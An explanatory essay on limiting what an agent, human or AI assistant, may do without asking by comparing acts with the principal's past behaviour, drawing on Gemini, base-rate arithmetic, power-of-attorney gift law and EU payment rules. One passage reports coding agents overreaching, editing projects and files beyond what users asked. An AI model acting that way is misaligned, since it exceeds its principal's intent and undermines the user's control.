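# Using a Principal's Past Behaviour to Limit What an Agent May Do Without Asking

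## What it means to limit an agent by its principal's past behaviour

An agent is a person or an AI system that acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. A solicitor who sells a client's house is an agent, and so is software that books its user's flights. Any such arrangement has to settle which acts the agent may take without asking the principal. The agent can do a good deal of damage if it never asks, but asking about everything would save the principal little work. Under one proposal, the *baseline rule*, the agent may act without asking only if the act fits what the principal has normally done. The summary of that normal conduct is called the *baseline*.

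Suppose Ines gives an AI assistant access to her email, calendar and bank account. On the last day of the month, a €96 electricity bill arrives from a supplier she has paid every month for years. The same day, a stranger accepts her emailed offer of €1,400 for a second-hand cello and wants the money by evening. Ines has also sent her brother €300 on the last day of every month for two years, but last week she told him over the phone that the payments would stop. Under the baseline rule, the assistant pays the bill, holds the cello money until Ines confirms, and sends her brother €300. Only the bill is handled exactly as Ines would want. The delay over the cello is a *false alarm*, in which the agent questions a proper act because it looks unusual. The transfer to her brother is a *miss*, in which the agent carries out an improper act, one that Ines would have stopped given the chance, because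 it looks usual.

Assistants with this kind of access are already in wide use. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Woodward (2026) announced that Google was making the task mode of Gemini, its AI assistant, free in six countries. The assistant draws on the user's emails, calendar, passwords and payment cards, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026). A user can set a hard spending cap beforehand, and Gemini is designed to pause for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". Both controls are *standing rules*, limits that the principal sets in advance in words or numbers, and neither depends on the user's past purchases. Under a baseline rule, the weekly grocery order would go through without confirmation, while a user's first purchase of a cello would need confirmation even if it fell below the cap. The difference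 matters to users because Google holds them responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, according to its help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

### How the rule works

The agent, or a bank or software firm working with it, keeps a record of the principal's past acts and reduces each one to a few features. For a payment, these might be the amount, recipient, time and type. Each new act then gets a score for how far its features differ from those on record. If the score is below a threshold, the agent acts without asking. Otherwise, it asks the principal first.

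Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces the choice of features to an early technical report on computer security by James P. Anderson, who wanted to catch intruders working under another user's name. Anderson proposed looking for use outside normal hours and for abnormal frequency of use, volumes of data and patterns of access to programs or files. Axelsson points out that all of these depend on some notion of what is normal for the particular user.

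A simple score for an amount is its distance from the past average, measured in standard deviations: *z* = |*x* − *m*| / *s*, where *x* is the new amount, *m* the average and *s* the standard deviation. If Ines's electricity bills average €90 with a standard deviation of €10, a bill of €96 scores 0.6. If her one-off purchases average €60 with a standard deviation of €50, the cello scores 26.8, and the designer might add 3 points because she has never paid this seller. The transfer to her brother, the only one of these payments she does not want, scores zero because it matches the record in amount, recipient, date and type. With a threshold of 3, the agent pays the bill and makes the transfer without asking, but asks her before buying the cello.

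Whether an action counts as "normal" depends heavily on choices that past behaviour does not settle. Newsroom America describes a demonstration in which Gemini traced a surprise electricity bill of $389 to a heat pump that switched on during peak pricing. Paying such a bill would be usual in recipient, date and type, and unusual only in amount. Whether the agent should ask first depends on how heavily the designer weighs the amount against the other features, and the customer's history does not determine those weights. It also does not determine the threshold for asking, which reflects how much interruption the principal will accept to avoid a given risk.

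Software that learns from its user's habits is more than thirty years old. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes (1993) built a program modelled on a personal assistant, which learned by observing and imitating the user. One of the paper's two prototypes scheduled meetings. According to a profile of Maes from Elon University, the user of such an agent can set how certain it must be before it makes a suggestion. Maes's agent also learned from the user's corrections and hypothetical examples, so the user could teach it things that past behaviour alone would not have shown.

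Horvitz (1999) described a split between researchers who wanted software to sense what users were doing and act for them, and researchers who preferred to improve users' direct control, and he sought principles for combining the two. A baseline rule combines them crudely, by automating usual acts and leaving the rest to direct control. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role left to the user. In its terms, the principal is close to an observer for usual acts and becomes an approver for unusual ones. The essay leaves open how an agent that must seek approval for consequential actions can reliably identify them. A baseline rule requires approval for unusual actions instead. It is much easier to compute whether an action is unusual, but unusual actions are not always consequential, or consequential actions unusual. A first visit to a new bakery is unusual but hardly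 matters, and a routine rent payment may be the largest of the month.

Asking also works only if someone can reply. Google warns in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. A baseline rule therefore needs to specify what the agent does when nobody replies. Waiting is usually safer, though the seller may have found another buyer for the cello by morning.

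### Identity, preference and authority

A record of past behaviour can be evidence about three separate things: identity (whether an act really comes from the principal or someone acting for her), preference (whether she would want it), and authority (whether she has allowed it). Much confusion about baseline rules comes from failing to distinguish them.

Security systems mostly use baselines to check identity. Axelsson describes systems that try to tell one user from another and flag abnormal behaviour because it may indicate a stolen identity. This inference is somewhat reasonable, since a thief rarely knows the owner's habits and usually wants to do something the owner doesn't do every day, such as emptying the account. But it concerns only who is acting. If Ines buys the cello herself, the purchase looks as strange as it would if a thief made it, yet she is still entitled to make it.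 The inference is much less useful when the agent is already known. The bank may be certain that the assistant is the one Ines installed, but the bank can't infer from that whether she still wants to support her brother.

A principal's past choices are evidence of their preferences, because people tend to keep wanting the same things. But the principal made those choices in the circumstances of the time, which may since have changed in ways the record doesn't show, for example after an unrecorded phone call.

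An agent's authority comes from the principal granting permission, and an accurate forecast of her wishes is not a grant. An accountant may know that a client would be glad to see her savings in a better-paying account, and still have no right to move them. Ines's monthly payments to her brother show what she does when the decision is hers, but not that she has handed the decision to anyone else. If a principal has long known of an agent's acts and let them continue, that can sometimes amount to permission, but the frequency of the acts is not enough on its own.

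Authority can also exist without preference, when an agent is permitted to do something its principal does not want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give coding agents (AI agents that write and edit software). One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace but asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it added extra files and altered the README, the file that introduces a project. Both agents went beyond what the principal asked for, which is *overreach*, but they may not have broken any permission, so a check on permissions alone might have missed it. The interviews rely on people's recollections, so they show that overreach can happen but not how often. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems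 distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

Practitioners in the same study described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or facing a deadline, so even explicit approvals are weaker evidence of what a principal would permit in future.

### Usual as a requirement and usual as a permission

The rule "act without asking only if the act is usual" makes past behaviour a necessary condition. The agent must ask before doing anything unusual, and a usual act may still need approval for some other reason. Removing "only" makes past behaviour a sufficient condition, so the agent may do, without asking, anything the principal has habitually done.

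A necessary condition can only shrink the set of acts that an agent takes without asking. If Google added one to Gemini and kept the spending cap and the pause before "Buy", every purchase that now needs a confirmation would still need it, and some steps that now go ahead freely would need one too. The user would therefore see more false alarms. A sufficient condition would remove the pause for habitual purchases, so the user would answer fewer questions but there would be more misses. It would also help a thief, who could do anything that matched the owner's habits without being challenged. Under a necessary condition, he would have to imitate those habits and also pass whatever other checks exist.

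The baseline rule defined above is the necessary version, but in practice it easily becomes the other. An assistant that has no standing rules, and that asks when the score is high and otherwise proceeds, is treating familiarity as permission, whatever its designer intended. This is how the transfer to Ines's brother went through. No one had decided that the assistant could make the transfer, and it proceeded only because nothing about the transfer was unusual.

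Computer security has long had names for the two kinds of control. Axelsson contrasts anomaly detection, which treats everything unusual for a given user as suspect, with what he calls policy detection, which relies on a decision made in advance about what behaviour is undesirable. Researchers were already proposing to combine the two in the late 1980s. Combining them also makes sense for delegation, because they have different weaknesses. Ines could have told the assistant to send her brother nothing more, which would have required no statistics. But she could hardly list in advance every odd payment that should prompt a question, and a fixed rule does not adapt when her circumstances change.

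### How often the agent asks, and about what

A business's AI agent might carry out 10,000 acts a month, 10 of them improper. If its baseline rule flags 80% of the improper acts and only 2% of the proper ones, the agent will ask about 8 improper acts and about 200 proper ones. That is roughly 208 questions a month, or seven a day, and about 4% of them concern an improper act. The agent will carry out the other two improper acts without asking.

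| | Agent asks | Agent goes ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper acts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Proper acts | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All acts | about 208 | about 9,792 | 10,000 |

Many people expect a share far higher than 4% because they consider how accurate the test is but neglect how rare improper acts are. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. If *p* is the proportion of acts that are improper, *d* the proportion of improper acts that the agent questions, and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of questions that concern an improper act is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share does not depend on the number of acts, so a household with 100 acts a month and the same rates would face about 25 questions a year, one of which would concern an improper act.

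Even if the rule picked out all ten improper acts, the share of questions that concern one would rise only from 4% to about 5%. For that share to reach half with detection still at 80%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08%, or eight false alarms a month. A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the rule will then miss more improper acts. To reduce both kinds of error, the designer needs more informative features.

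Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection with less favourable numbers. He imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only two thirds of the alarms are genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot, as long as intrusions stay rare. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the fallacy persisted and that the field had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails.

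The misses are easy to overlook because 99.9% of all acts were proper to begin with. When the business's agent goes ahead without asking, the act is proper 99.98% of the time, which is only 0.08 percentage points higher. Counting misses also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Two wrongly repeated grocery orders are a nuisance, but two transfers to a fraudster may cost more than all the other errors of the year.

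All of this assumes that the person who answers the agent's questions reads them. Axelsson expected a security officer who met mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all, and he recalled old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when false alarms have made the staff lax. The AI company Anthropic (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, it also showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary requests, and 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures in support of a product that replaces the prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so people guarding their own money may well do better. If they did no better,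 though, they would stop only about one of the eight improper acts that the business's agent asks about, and nine of the ten would go through.

The arithmetic also depends on the baseline staying accurate, but people's habits change for legitimate reasons, such as moving house, falling ill or retiring. This *habit drift* produces false alarms until the record reflects the new behaviour. Someone with bad intentions can also shift the baseline deliberately, using a series of small acts to make a later harmful one look ordinary, which is called *baseline poisoning*. A record detailed enough to separate the usual from the unusual in Ines's life also exposes her health, family and whereabouts to whoever holds it. And some decisions have no precedent. Most people sell a family home only once or twice in their lives, and a daughter managing her father's affairs after he develops dementia may have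 to decide whether to sell his when he can no longer answer questions about it.

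## Gifts made under a power of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which a principal authorises an agent to act for her, usually over money and property. Many people sign one so that a relative can pay the bills if they fall ill. But under the US common law rules collected in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent loses the authority to do an act once he has notice that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to do it herself. A written document can provide otherwise, and powers of attorney meant for old age do. The agent then keeps his authority when the principal can no longer check his work or answer his questions.

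Gifts are harder to assess than other transactions an agent makes. When an agent pays a care home or sells shares, the principal gets something in return, and a reader of the accounts can judge whether the price was fair. A gift brings her nothing that appears in the accounts, and the recipient is often the agent or the agent's children. A principal in good health could settle whether the gift was proper by consenting to it. But under the Restatement, her consent to an agent's self-dealing counts only if the agent has disclosed the material facts, and someone with advanced dementia cannot understand them.

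In 1983 the Law Commission, which proposes reforms to English law, recommended limits on gifts made under a power of attorney. It did not expect deliberate fraud to be common, and worried more about relatives who would persuade themselves that the principal would have wanted to reward them for their help. The Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people in England and Wales who lack mental capacity, dealt with two such relatives in *MJ and JM v The Public Guardian* (2013). Judge Denzil Lush quoted the Commission's reasoning in that case.

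### The American rule

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model law that US states adopt with their own changes. Section 217 covers gifts, and its wording is nearly identical in the Colorado Code's *§ 15-14-740. Gifts* (2021), the Utah Legislature's *75A-2-217 Gifts* (2024) and the West Virginia Legislature's *§39B-2-117. Gifts*.

An agent may make gifts only if the principal has expressly granted that power. The official comment printed in the Colorado Code cites a separate section of the Act that requires a specific grant, so general words about managing the principal's property are not enough.

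If the principal has granted the power in general terms ("my agent may make gifts"), the agent may give each recipient no more in a year than the annual exclusion from federal gift tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS, 2025) kept that figure at $19,000 for 2026, and *IRS Releases 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it rises to $20,000 for 2027. The cap doubles if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift for tax purposes. It applies whether or not the gift would qualify for the exclusion, so the exclusion serves here only as a convenient dollar amount that others keep up to date.

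The cap limits the amount per recipient but not the number of recipients. An agent for a widow with eight children and grandchildren could give away $152,000 in 2026 without breaching it, so the remaining conditions are important for limiting the total.

The agent may make a gift only if he determines that it is consistent with the principal's objectives, if he actually knows them. If he does not, he must determine whether the gift is consistent with her best interest, based on all relevant factors. The listed factors are the value and nature of her property, her foreseeable obligations and needs, tax savings, her eligibility for public benefits, and her "personal history of making or joining in making gifts". The text attaches no weight to the order of these factors, and the official comment describes them as illustrative.

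An agent therefore turns to the principal's habits only when he does not know what she wants. If Ines lived in Colorado and her agent knew she had told her brother the payments would stop, the agent would have to stop them, even after two years of regular transfers. If the agent did not know this, the transfers would be a reason to continue, but he would also have to consider whether she could still afford them.

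The cap applies even when a gift matches the principal's past behaviour. Suppose a father has given each of his daughters $50,000 every Christmas for ten years. Despite this clear baseline, under a general grant his agent may give each daughter only $19,000 in 2026. The agent could continue the $50,000 gifts only if the document gave the agent broader authority. The cap can therefore block gifts the principal would have made himself, but it is reasonable because the person who reports the habit may be the person who benefits from it.

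Michigan and New Hampshire have both dropped the cap. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), in force since July 2024, an agent with general gift authority may make gifts of any size that fit the principal's known objectives or, if those are unknown, her best interest. The New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Section 564-E:217* (2022) applies the same test, also without a cap. Its list of factors puts evidence of the principal's intent first and her history of lifetime gifts second.

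Lawmakers in both states described the harm they feared instead of setting a number. A Michigan agent must consider what private nursing care would cost. A New Hampshire agent must consider whether the gift could disqualify the principal from Medicaid, the public health programme for people with few means, while leaving her unable to pay for her needs. The agent must also consider whether the gift could push her into a nursing home too early.

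This approach fits individual cases better than a cap does, since a $19,000 gift matters far more to someone with $30,000 in savings than to a millionaire. But it relies on the judgment of an agent who may also be the recipient. The cap is the only part of section 217 that an outsider can check from bank statements alone.

### The English rule

Section 12 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs gifts under a lasting power of attorney, the English kind that survives a loss of capacity. The agent, whom English law calls the attorney, may give to people related to or connected with the principal, including himself, but only on customary occasions. These are births, marriages, civil partnerships, their anniversaries, and other times when families or friends usually exchange presents. He may also give to a charity that the principal supported or might have been expected to support. The Act sets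 no maximum value for either kind of gift, but the value must not be unreasonable in the circumstances, particularly given the size of the principal's estate.

The test of customary occasions takes its baseline from what families in general do. An attorney can therefore give a modest birthday present even if the principal never gave one, but may not be allowed to continue a habit of giving that was particular to her. An English attorney could not keep sending Ines's brother €300 on the last day of each month as a gift, because that is not a customary occasion for presents.

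The attorney might be able to justify the payments as support. The Office of the Public Guardian, which supervises attorneys, accepts in its guidance *Giving Gifts* that an attorney may normally provide for another person's needs if the principal did so in the past, or if it is reasonable to conclude that she would have. Even so, the payment must be in her best interests when it is made, and the attorney should apply to the court if he is unsure whether an obligation exists.

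Section 12 makes the principal's past giving relevant only to charitable gifts, and even then it is not essential. Lush noted that the words "might be expected to make" allow gifts to charities the principal has not supported before, which comparable laws in some other common law countries generally do not. An attorney could make a first donation to the hospice that nursed the principal's husband, whereas a baseline rule would require him to ask someone first.

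The principal's record of giving matters again when the attorney judges whether a gift is reasonable. The Office of the Public Guardian lists several factors to consider, beginning with whether the principal was in the habit of making gifts or loans of a particular size before she lost capacity. The list later includes her life expectancy, the cost of her future care and the gift's effect on her will. The office also warns that a decision in someone's best interests is not the same as the decision she would have made, so even a perfect forecast of her choice would not settle whether the gift is reasonable. A generous woman might well have given her savings to her grandchildren, but she may now need the money for care home fees.

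An American principal can widen her agent's gift powers by saying so in the document, whereas an English principal can only narrow them. If an English principal writes that her attorney should make larger gifts, he must consider this as a preference but need not follow it. Only the Court of Protection can approve gifts beyond those allowed by section 12 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The Office of the Public Guardian cannot. Giving away a house is almost certainly outside an attorney's powers, even if the principal used to say who should have it.

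### The watches and the £20 gifts

*MJ and JM* concerned GM, a 93-year-old woman with vascular dementia who lived in a care home. When her daughter Barbara died in 2010, GM inherited just over £300,000 on top of just under £200,000 of her own. The court appointed MJ and JM, two relatives of her late husband, as her deputies (agents chosen by the court). The order gave them power to make gifts in terms close to those of section 12.

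MJ bought herself a Rolex for £18,275, and JM bought an Omega for £17,000. They bought rings and designer handbags, took £20,000 each in cash, gave £10,000 to each of six close relatives, and donated to nine charities. Each also used GM's money to buy a car and a computer, which they described as expenses. They asked the court to approve all of it afterwards.

| | Given or spent | Approved |
|---|---|---|
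| The deputies and their families | £171,407.50 | £13,500 |
| Charities | £57,352 | £57,352 |
| Barbara's friend and her family | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Cars and computers | £46,552.24 | nothing |
| Total | £277,811.74 | £73,352 |

The deputies argued that they had known GM all their lives and had done what she would have wanted. She had made no will, so Lush compared their gifts with her own past giving. The deputies conceded that her cash gifts had tended to be around £20. She had also once bought MJ's daughter a fan heater for university and set up a direct debit of £20 a month to the National Deaf Children's Society, to which the deputies gave nothing. When an official visitor asked GM whether she would give the two women money, she replied, "Why? They've never given me any money." Lush found the deputies' gifts to themselves and their families "completely out of character" and not in her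 best interests, and he also held it against them that they had never consulted her.

Her history helps explain what the judge refused, but he based the £13,500 he approved on tax law. Lush allowed a small margin beyond the deputies' strict authority so that trivial cases would not swamp the court. He measured it by two inheritance tax exemptions: £3,000 a year, plus £250 for each of up to ten people. With six relatives besides the deputies, that came to £4,500 a year, or £13,500 over three years. He limited the margin to cases where the principal had a life expectancy under five years and an estate above £325,000, the gifts were affordable, and there was no evidence that the principal would object. The deputies' presumed share was £1,500 each per year, far more than £20.

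Lush approved every donation to charity, noting only that the Public Guardian had not asked for directions about them. The donations equalled about 239 years of GM's direct debit. They included £5,000 each for Guide Dogs for the Blind and Derbyshire Wildlife, although GM had answered "I don't think so" and "No" when the visitor mentioned those causes. If the court had applied her baseline strictly, it would have refused nearly every gift. That might have been too harsh, because GM formed her habit of giving £20 before she inherited £300,000, and nobody knows what she would have given once she was richer.

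Lush looked at two Canadian provinces with fixed limits. Alberta capped an agent's total gifts at 5% of the principal's taxable income for the previous year. British Columbia capped them at 10% or $5,000, whichever was lower. GM's income was about £200 a week, so she could have given at most about £520 a year under Alberta's rule and £1,040 under British Columbia's. Lush was not entirely convinced that these limits struck the right balance, but he took them as a sign that the threshold for a reasonable gift is likely to be low.

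The case also involved a dispute about GM's clothes. She liked choosing her own at sales in the care home, and was fond of sequined dresses. The deputies objected that she would once have found such clothes inappropriate. The care home manager thought that an extra £100 a year for clothes would significantly improve GM's life, and the Public Guardian thought that she could still make these choices and that her deputies should support her in them. The deputies held GM to her past tastes on a matter she could still decide for herself, yet disregarded her past where more than £200,000 was at stake. A baseline drawn from past behaviour is a poor reason to overrule a principal who can say what she wants now.

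Lush removed both deputies and held them liable to GM's estate for £204,459.74. He added that if they had applied beforehand, he might have let them make gifts to themselves and their families to reduce inheritance tax, but only if GM had left them the rest of her estate in a will. The court could therefore have approved gifts well beyond those she usually made, if it had evidence of her wishes that did not come only from the recipients.

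### What past giving can and cannot do

The gift rules give the principal's past behaviour much less weight than a baseline rule would. A gift must first fall within a limit that does not depend on her habits, whether that is a dollar cap or a customary occasion. European payment law similarly limits the amount of some payments that skip authentication when the payer's pattern is normal. For a gift within the limit, the American statutes put the principal's known objectives before anything the agent might infer from her past. Her habits count only after that, alongside her needs, her means and the tax position.

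Under this arrangement, some gifts may be perfectly proper but still exceed the agent's authority. In England these go to the Court of Protection, whose judges can hear evidence and, in most gift applications, have an independent lawyer investigate on the principal's behalf. When the principal can't be asked, this is far better than having the agent guess. But it is also slow and expensive, and the court, like a tired user, has to limit how many questions it takes. Lush said it lacked the resources to deal with every small excess.

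A court also cannot prevent a gift that the agent makes before applying for approval. MJ and JM had not read the official code of practice for deputies. GM was protected because somebody could examine the accounts afterwards and order repayment, with repayment backed by a £275,000 security bond, a form of insurance against a deputy's misconduct.

### When toleration becomes permission

Agency law gives past dealings considerably more weight outside the gift rules. Section 2.02 of the Restatement, set out in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), authorises an agent to do what the principal has stated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. An agent asked to drive a package across the country, for example, may buy petrol on the principal's account. Courts consider the context, including past dealings between the two, when deciding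 what the agent could reasonably understand.

The Court of Appeals of Kentucky, in *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (1990), applied this reasoning to a church that had hired Bill Hogan to paint its building. On earlier jobs the church had let him hire his brother Sam as a helper. This time the elders decided that Gary Petty should help if anyone was needed, but nobody told Bill that he had to use Petty. He hired Sam, who fell and broke his arm. The court held that Bill had implied authority to hire his brother, counting "prior similar practices" among the most important factors. Sam was therefore an employee entitled to claim compensation.

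Past practice was only part of the case. One person could not paint the high parts of the building alone, and an elder had told Bill that Petty was hard to reach. The elders had changed their minds, but their decision had no effect because no one told Bill, their agent. Ines made the same mistake when she told her brother, but not her assistant, that the payments would stop.

GM's £20 gifts were her own acts, while the Kentucky court in the church's case looked at what an agent had done and his principal had tolerated. Such toleration is better evidence of authority, because it concerns what the principal allows the agent to do. But it can also reward an agent for exceeding his instructions. Suppose a bookkeeper may spend £50 on supplies without asking. He spends £80, and his employer notices but says nothing, to avoid a quarrel. After a year of £80 orders, the bookkeeper can reasonably believe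 that £80 is allowed, and he may try £100, even though his employer has never decided to raise the limit.

In *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937), the Supreme Court of Arkansas considered when a principal's past acquiescence gives an agent authority. John Holman, a local insurance agent, had promised a company immediate cover against dishonesty by a new collector, who disappeared within about a week with the takings and a company car. Holman's written authority did not cover such promises, but he claimed to have been making them for ten years without objection. The court accepted the principle, quoted from the first Restatement of Agency, that acquiescence in a series of acts indicates authority for similar acts in future. But it found against the company that had relied on Holman's promise, because a principal cannot acquiesce in something she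 does not know about. The evidence showed that Holman's superiors had known on only one occasion, which was not enough to make a series.

Those limits protect a principal who is unaware of what her agent does, but do little for one who sees it and stays silent because she is busy or polite. She can withdraw his authority, but under the American Law Institute's rules the withdrawal takes effect only when he has notice of it. His authority also ends if circumstances change so much that he should realise she would no longer agree, though he is left to judge whether they have.

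The gift rules largely prevent an agent from gaining authority by repeating gifts that the principal never challenges. Because the Uniform Act requires an express grant, ten years of unchallenged cheques do not add a gift power to a document that lacks one. Under section 217, the relevant history is the principal's own. In England, Lush looked to GM's habits before she lost capacity, so the agent's later gifts could not affect the baseline. MJ and JM could not have made £10,000 presents normal by repeating them every Christmas. GM's silence could not have authorised the presents either, since the visitor found that she had no idea anyone had made gifts on her behalf.

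## European payments that skip authentication when the payer's pattern is normal

An attorney who is unsure about a gift can apply to a court, but that takes lawyers and evidence. It is much easier for a bank with doubts about an online payment to ask the customer to prove who she is, often by unlocking an app on her phone. EU law normally requires this check, called *strong customer authentication*, for electronic payments. But it lets banks skip the check for some payments that fit the customer's usual pattern, which is close to a baseline rule written into law.

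The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains the detailed rules, which have applied since September 2019. The payer must supply at least two elements from the categories of knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint), which together produce a single-use code. For a remote payment, such as an online purchase, the payer must also see the amount and the payee, and the code is valid only for that amount and payee. If malware on Ines's laptop replaced her electricity supplier's account with a thief's, the code would no longer match and the payment would fail.

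Payment service providers (banks, card issuers and similar firms) may skip authentication under several exemptions, but only one, for *transaction risk analysis*, depends on how the customer has behaved in the past. Others include contactless payments of up to €50, remote payments of up to €30, payments at parking meters, and transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank. Two more work like standing rules. A customer can list trusted payees, or set up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. She must authenticate when she creates the list or starts the series, and her provider may then let later payments through without asking again.

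### What Article 18 requires

Under Article 18 of the regulation, a remote payment may skip authentication only under three conditions. The provider's recent fraud rate for that type of payment must not exceed a reference rate. The amount must not exceed a threshold, which is higher for providers with less fraud. A real-time analysis must have found no "abnormal spending or behavioural pattern of the payer", nor any of five other warning signs. The regulation's annex sets the reference rates and thresholds, with separate rates for cards and for credit transfers, in which the payer's bank sends money directly to another account.

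| Largest payment that may skip authentication | Highest permitted fraud rate: remote card payments | Highest permitted fraud rate: remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A card provider with 13 cents of fraud in every €100 of remote payments may therefore exempt payments of up to €100. To exempt payments of up to €500, it must keep fraud to 1 cent in every €100. The exemption does not cover payments above €500, however regular they are.

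Two of the other five warning signs also depend on what is normal for the payer: an abnormal location, and unusual information about her device or software. The remaining three are malware, a known fraud scenario and a payee in a high-risk location. In an official answer on how to apply Article 18, the European Banking Authority (EBA) expects providers to check for all six signs as far as they can.

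Article 18(3) requires a provider to consider the customer's previous spending patterns, the transaction histories of all its customers, and any payment that looks abnormal against the customer's own history. If the provider supplied the device or software used to pay, it must also consider where the payer and payee are. It must then combine these factors into a risk score for each payment. The regulation leaves the provider to decide how to build a profile from past payments, how much history is enough, and how far a payment must depart from the pattern before it counts as abnormal, all of which greatly affect the result.

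Ines's €1,400 payment for the cello would need authentication because of its size alone. Her €300 transfer to her brother could skip it only if her bank's fraud rate for remote credit transfers was no more than 0.005%. Her €96 electricity bill could skip it even if that rate was three times as high.

This is the necessary version of the baseline rule, and a provider may still demand authentication when a payment meets every condition. The baseline also does less here than it did for Ines's assistant, because it replaces only a check on the payer's identity, and someone still has to decide to make the payment and place the order. A false alarm takes Ines a few seconds to clear on her phone, so a provider can tolerate many more of them than a court could.

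### How a provider keeps the exemption

A provider calculates its fraud rate over a rolling 90-day period by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments of a given type by the value of all remote payments of that type. If the rate rises above the reference rate, the provider must immediately tell its supervisor and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can start again once its rate has been at or below the reference rate for one quarter and it has given the supervisor evidence of the improvement.

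A provider's freedom to rely on its customers' habits thus depends on how well this has worked, which was not true under any of the gift rules. But the measure is rather blunt because it combines authenticated and exempted payments. Suppose a provider handles €80 million of authenticated card payments in a quarter, with a fraud rate of 0.02%, and €20 million of exempted ones, with a rate of 0.2%. Its overall rate is 0.056%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250. Yet the fraud rate for exempted payments is ten times the rate for authenticated ones, and well above even the 0.13% in the annex. The provider must record fraud separately for each exemption and show the figures to its supervisor on request, but the combined rate determines whether it keeps the exemption.

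The regulation also sets no limit on false alarms. A provider could require authentication for half of its customers' ordinary purchases and still comply, although it would probably lose customers.

Article 3 requires the provider's methodology, model and reported fraud rates to be audited at least once a year. The auditor must know IT security and payments and be operationally independent. An external auditor must carry out the audit in the first year the provider uses the exemption and at least every three years after that. These audits make it harder for a provider to understate its fraud rate, which it has an incentive to do.

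A provider that skips authentication under an exemption assumes liability for unauthorised payments, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. This is sensible because the firm that decides when to ask the payer also pays if it fails to ask when it should. Google, by contrast, leaves users to pay for Gemini's unexpected purchases.

Even so, customers bore about 38% of all losses from card fraud in 2024. That figure includes authenticated payments, so it does not show how often customers paid for fraud on exempted ones. The split also varied widely between countries, with providers bearing more than 80% of losses in Ireland and customers bearing most of them in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania. The EBA and ECB suggest several possible reasons, including differences in how countries interpret "authorised payment" and "gross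 negligence" by the customer.

### Normal patterns compared with listed payees

The same report covers payments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for each half-year from 2022 to 2024. In 2024, transaction risk analysis accounted for about 29% of remote card payments made without authentication, by number, more than any other exemption.

Providers rarely used the exemption for remote credit transfers, although fraud on these transfers was only 0.001% by value, well below the strictest rate in the annex. The EBA and ECB think this may be because providers put security ahead of convenience. Many transfers would also have been too large for the exemption, since the average credit transfer was worth €5,370, against about €36 for a card payment.

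The table below gives the value of fraud as a percentage of the value of remote card payments under three of the exemptions.

| Half-year | Transaction risk analysis | Payees listed in advance | Recurring payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Second half of 2022 | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.13% |
| First half of 2023 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.17% |
| Second half of 2023 | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.16% |
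| First half of 2024 | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| Second half of 2024 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.13% |

In 2024, payments that skipped authentication because the pattern looked normal had three to four times as much fraud as payments to payees the customer had listed. These figures are only weak evidence that a customer's explicit list is a better guide than her habits, though that may well be true.

The result depends on the year. In the second half of 2022, listed payees had by far the higher fraud rate. That rate then fell by about 90% in two years. The EBA and ECB do not explain the fall, and they advise caution about trends over such a short period.

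Fraud also depends on the kind of standing rule. Recurring payments also rely on the customer's advance approval, but from the second half of 2022 they had more fraud than payments exempted through risk analysis. This may be because a fraudster who gets past the first authentication can then collect every later payment in the series.

The figures for other kinds of payment are also inconclusive. For remote payments with e-money, such as a balance in an online wallet, the fraud rate in 2024 was 0.142% under risk analysis and 0.023% for listed payees, a much larger gap than for cards. For credit transfers, listed payees had the higher rate, about 0.004% in both halves of 2024, compared with 0.001% and then 0.003% under risk analysis. Adding a payee to the list requires authentication, but this gives little protection if a fraudster persuades the customer to add him.

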